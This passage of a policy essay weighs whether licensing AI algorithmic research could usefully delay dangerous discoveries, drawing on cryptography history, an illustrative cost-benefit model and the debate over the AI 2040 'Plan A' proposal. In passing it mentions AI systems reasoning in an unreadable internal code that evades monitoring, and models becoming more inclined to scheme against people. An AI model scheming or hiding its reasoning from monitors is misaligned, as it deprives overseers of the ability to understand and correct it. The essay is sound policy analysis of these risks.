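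Other biases work in the opposite direction. Historians may overlook secrets that outsiders found within a month, because they make dull stories. Governments also hide ideas that seem valuable, and those usually attract more searchers. If these cases are typical of valuable secrets, ordinary discoveries would take longer to find again.

The outsiders in the cryptography cases were also free to search. A licence might stop many outside AI researchers as well as the leading group, which would lengthen the time before rediscovery. GCHQ's five-year lead is therefore a better guide to the delay a government could gain by stopping one leading laboratory than to the delay from a strict international licence.

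### Why an AI gap might be shorter or longer

Far more people work on AI than worked on cryptography in the 1970s. If the chance of discovery rises in proportion to the number of searchers, ten times as many people would have found differential cryptanalysis in about a year and a half. The real speedup would probably be smaller, because people tend to try similar ideas. AI agents could shorten the time further by testing ideas that no human thought worth trying.

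AI companies also reveal more about their discoveries than GCHQ did, because they sell products based on them. But a company stopped by licensing would have no product for rivals to learn from, so the time rediscovery took in cryptography may be a better guide to that case than the four months DeepSeek and Moonshot took to match OpenAI's first reasoning model.

AI research also has physical bottlenecks, though they are less severe than those for a hydrogen bomb. Limits on compute would delay the rediscovery of methods that need large experiments, but would have much less effect on methods that a researcher could test on a single machine, as Biham and Shamir tested theirs.

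The gaps are probably longest for the ideas that worry Clancy most, those whose value nobody foresees. Thousands of people now look for cheaper ways to train language models, so others might rediscover a secret improvement of that kind within months. A method that does little for today's language models but would transform some other kind of system is more like differential cryptanalysis, whose value was hard to appreciate while everyone was attacking a code built to resist it. Outsiders might take many years to find such a method, but a regulator would probably not know to restrict it either.

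## What the delay is worth and what it costs

A licence that delays a discovery by several years is not futile, but it may still do more harm than good. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts suspects that people who dismiss slowing AI often treat any temporary delay as no delay at all, though she admits this may be unfair to them. She thinks the length of a delay is an ordinary finite quantity. We therefore have to ask how long the delay would be and what we would give up for it.

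### Weighing a year of delay

A simple way to compare the gains and costs is

net value = D × (V − B − R) − E − X

Here *D* is the expected delay in years and *V* is the value of an extra year of preparation. *B* is the value of the benefits people miss by waiting a year, and *R* is the harm from a year of hampered safety research. *E* is the cost of enforcement, and *X* is the added danger if a less careful group finds the idea first.

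Adding these up requires a common unit, so one point is worth as much as lowering the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. The table uses invented numbers to compare two licences that each delay an idea by one year.

| | People use the year well | People waste much of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year's preparation (V) | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Benefits lost per year (B) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
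| Harm to safety research per year (R) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Enforcement (E) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Added danger (X) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Net value of a one-year delay | +1.0 | −0.5 |

If people use the delay well, it is worthwhile once it exceeds six months. If they waste much of it, it has to exceed two years, so a one-year delay would not be worthwhile. For an idea that ten groups would otherwise find in 0.45 years, a licence would have to remove about 53% of the effective search to delay the discovery by six months and about 82% to delay it by two years.

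If critics are right that the delay is close to zero, the licence brings only the burden of enforcement and the added danger, so it does more harm than good. But a long delay would not by itself justify the licence. If a year's preparation is worth less than the benefits and safety research lost to gain it, a longer delay makes things worse.

People disagree about the value of preparation at least as much as about the length of the delay. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if companies keep racing. On that view, a year of delay could easily reduce the risk by several percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can't expect preparation to reduce it by more than one point, and would reject both licences in the table.

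People could lose large benefits by waiting. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then save more people now living than it lost only if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by about one percentage point or more. Bostrom adds that the delay matters much less to someone who gives future generations equal weight, because avoiding extinction is then far more important than starting early.

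Caution has delayed valuable technologies before. One of Grace's examples is a US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. The bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide, though nobody knows how many an earlier vaccine would have saved.

A research licence would sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits than a ban, since people could keep using the models they already had. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the *AI 2040* scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that even deliberately slowed AI could bring cures for cancer by 2035. If so, most of the benefits would arrive during the delay. But he assumes companies keep training much better models, which a strict licence might prevent.

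Licensing could also delay safety research, which often requires experiments with new training methods. One *AI 2040* author thinks it is probably impossible to solve the safety problem without making some algorithmic progress as a side effect. Regulators could exempt safety work, but they would then have to decide which projects qualified.

### What people could do with the time

Some preparation has to wait until researchers know what kind of system they are dealing with. Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six more months to build and test a system's controls after everything else works. Those six months could be worth far more than six months at the start. A research licence mostly gains time before the discovery, when nobody can yet study the new method. Grace lists a related objection, that the best strategy might be to get as close as possible to dangerous AI and then stop to do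 safety work.

An earlier delay can help institutions and agreements. Alexander expects it to take one or two years to develop the technology that would let the United States and China monitor each other's data centres, so even a one-year delay might determine whether it is ready in time. Regulators also need time to hire. One participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040* estimated that a government agency can't easily more than double its staff in a year. At that rate, an office of 50 people would need two years to reach 200.

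Some people would use a delay of several decades to make humans more intelligent, for instance through genetic engineering, and leave the hardest decisions about AI to those smarter humans. One of the people who wrote the scenario replied that smarter humans might build superintelligence faster.

If nobody prepares, a delay only postpones the risk. It could even increase the risk, because chips would keep improving and accumulating. If the compute used for notable models kept growing 4.1-fold a year, a method that arrived two years late could immediately run on about 17 times as much compute, so its effects might be more sudden. Researchers might also keep working in private and release several years of results as soon as the restrictions ended.

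One participant in the discussion argued that a shutdown of AI development could do more harm than good if chip production and chip research continued as usual. Reducing the supply of chips as well would slow the restart of progress if the agreement collapsed. MIRI's draft treaty restricts both chips and research, but a licence for algorithmic research alone would not have this protection.

Agreements can also end before people have finished preparing. Alexander's example is New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which broke down in 2023 over the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026. He also expects other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, to add up over a long delay and eventually outweigh the remaining danger from AI, though he thinks this would take decades. Bostrom similarly argues that superintelligence might protect people from such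 threats if it arrived early and worked as intended.

### When the law stops careful people first

Licensing most easily stops people who obey the law, who may also be the most careful about safety. According to Grace, an earlier essay by Alexander makes a version of this objection, arguing that if safety campaigners slow AI research, they will mainly slow American companies, especially the friendliest and most careful ones, so someone more reckless will develop the technology first.

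Suppose ten equally skilled groups are looking for an idea, and eight are careful and two are reckless. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if a careful group finds it first and 20% if a reckless group does. (These numbers are also invented.) Without licensing, the reckless groups have a 20% chance of being first, and the overall risk is 8%. If licensing stops six of the careful groups but can't stop the two reckless ones, the reckless groups have a 50% chance of being first, and the overall risk rises to 12.5%.

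In the earlier worked example, cutting ten groups to four delayed the discovery by about eight months on average. Those eight months would have to lower the risk by more than 4.5 percentage points before the licence did any good. That 4.5-point rise in risk would disappear only if the law stopped the same share of careful and reckless groups.

A group breaking the law might also be more dangerous than the same group working openly, because it could not easily ask outside experts for advice and would have good reason to conceal accidents.

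Defenders can reply that a licensing authority chooses whom to approve, so it could help careful groups find the idea first. Suppose it licenses four of the careful groups and gives them enough staff and chips to work twice as fast. They would then search as much as the original eight, and the reckless groups' chance of being first would return to 20%. But the field as a whole would also find the idea as quickly as before, so the authority would have given up the delay to protect the careful groups' lead.

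That lead could still be valuable if a licensed team kept its discovery secret. In the example, the authority could tell the other three licensed teams to stop searching. Only the two reckless groups would still be looking, and they would need a little over two years on average to find the idea. They would have an 80% chance of not finding it within the six months that Bostrom's developer needs. If all nine of the finder's original rivals were still searching, that chance would be only 37%. A licence can therefore lengthen the lead after a discovery even when it doesn't delay the discovery.

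The team could use the lead to warn others, but a public warning would also be a hint to rivals, as o1 was to DeepSeek and Moonshot. A confidential warning to governments would be safer, and could go through the secure channels that MIRI's draft treaty provides for reporting accidental discoveries. But governments might be tempted to use the method themselves.

Groups beyond the law's reach might also hold back for their own reasons. Grace notes that scientists in different countries have barely pursued human cloning, although their governments made no explicit agreement to avoid it. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who used gene editing on babies. If foreign governments and researchers came to fear a particular kind of AI as much as the licensing country did, the selection effect would be weaker. But so far, AI companies have had much more money to gain from continuing than cloning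 researchers did.

### The dispute over Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040*, which recommends a course of action called Plan A. Under Plan A, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move existing chips to data centres that both countries can inspect. They gradually raise the permitted level of AI capability, then pause in the mid-2030s when AI systems are about as able as the best human experts. Those systems spend several years helping with safety research before anyone builds superintelligence.

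Plan A has no general licence for algorithmic research. Regulators can ban methods they consider dangerous, and companies have to make most of their progress by training with more compute. *AI 2040* justifies this on the grounds that chips are easier to control than ideas. It estimates that a secret Chinese project might have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, or about 1/400 of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. A published method as valuable as the transformer, with its estimated 352-fold saving in compute, could let the project do nearly as much with its hidden chips as the world could previously do with all of its chips.

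The authors nevertheless want nearly all AI research to be public, including code and training methods. Companies would keep secret only the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, and some other sensitive information such as parts of the training data. The authors guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this arrangement, and about 47% if researchers worked at guarded sites but could come and go, because people can memorise an algorithm. Reducing the leak to about 14% would require confining researchers to the sites and cutting off their communications. The authors say they are not security experts, but if their guesses are roughly right, guarding the sites without confining researchers would keep only another fifth of the progress from spreading.

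They favor openness despite that drawback because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. If research stayed private, officials deciding which methods to allow would depend on advice from the companies they were regulating. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a METR researcher, describes how hard it is to assess companies from outside. When METR prepared a report on the risk of losing control of AI, it had to justify each question in advance and could not just ask companies to describe their training in detail. For months, only a few of its staff could see and discuss all the answers. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, instead of asking for the blueprints.

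With open research, outside scientists could notice dangers nobody had thought to ask about, and rival companies would have good reason to report each other's violations. But the METR researcher concedes that companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The researcher expects the world will most likely have to settle for independent audits.

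The plan also predicts that openness would weaken the race for new methods. Its example is a system that reasons in its own internal code instead of readable English, which would make it harder to monitor. Each company might develop such a system today for fear that a competitor will do so first. If companies could see each other's research, they could safely wait.

Bostrom's earlier analysis gives reasons to doubt that openness would slow research much. He agrees that companies may invest less if they can't profit from exclusive knowledge. But shared knowledge prevents duplicated work, researchers like to build reputations by publishing, and a company still has a head start while others learn to copy its idea. He concludes that a rule requiring openness could either speed up or slow down progress. A participant in the online discussion reported that one of the plan's authors had conceded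 on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, not openness.

Bostrom also worried about the end of a race. If everyone has the same algorithms, a careful developer may lose its lead by pausing for six months or by adding a safety measure that makes its system slower. Plan A tries to solve this by limiting all the leading developers together, so its case for openness depends heavily on those limits holding. If the agreement collapsed, the published methods would leave more developers close to the frontier. But openness would also make it harder for one company or government to monopolise the most powerful AI, which Bostrom and Plan A both count as a benefit.

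The participant who proposed security clearances wanted almost the opposite policy, with criminal penalties for researchers who pass on advanced AI knowledge and American and Chinese officials working inside each other's laboratories. The participant considered this second best to closing the laboratories altogether, and argued that Plan A does too little to stop someone from finding and publishing an algorithm that could run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Any delay would help by giving people more time to find a way out that nobody can yet foresee.

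Another participant asked how this would prevent secret government projects. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn about a dangerous algorithm, and both would have enough chips to use it in secret. The critic replied that this would be slightly better than telling everyone, but still put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%. That estimate is a personal guess, but it implies that restricting publication is useful mainly before anyone has found the algorithm. The critic's case therefore depends much more on slowing discovery than on limiting who learns about the algorithm afterward.

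One of the plan's authors argued that stopping researchers from discussing certain ideas with each other would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers of AI and companies' safety claims, in addition to the usual harms of restricting speech. The author was still open to stricter rules if they won enough political support and someone found a way to limit these harms. The critic doubted that more information would persuade anyone who was not already worried, and wanted to ban new models altogether, which would leave the public with fewer safety claims to judge. But if companies keep building more capable systems, the public has much more to lose from secrecy.

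Another objection to both Plan A and licensing is that a technique can spread before regulators act. In one participant's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that seems to make its model smarter. By the time American regulators raise the matter with Indian regulators, companies in Europe and the United States have probably copied the technique. World leaders reach an agreement only months later, after tests hint that the technique might be making AI systems more inclined to scheme against people. The participant thought that this kind of regulation could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two, and that it would favor the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules. Governments could more easily count and destroy the machines that make advanced chips than regulate algorithms.

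If licensing can at most double the time needed to find an idea, one that would have taken a year would take at most two. The value of that extra year would depend on how well people used it. For an idea that would have taken a month, the delay would be at most one more month, which is too little in either of the invented cases to justify enforcement and the added danger.

Another participant also pointed out that a government can publish a secret algorithm later if secrecy turns out to be a mistake, but it can't make a published one secret again. This favours keeping the most dangerous methods secret at first, even if most research is open. Regulators would still need to recognise those methods before researchers published them.

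Grace suggests an arrangement that might encourage researchers to cooperate. A journal could check a result, announce that it existed without giving details, and record who found it for later release. Leo Szilard and other physicists did something similar in the 1940s to keep their nuclear research from helping Germany. Researchers would eventually get credit, so they would have less reason to break the rules by publishing. But even a bare announcement could show rivals that a method worked, and the public still couldn't judge whether the method was safe.
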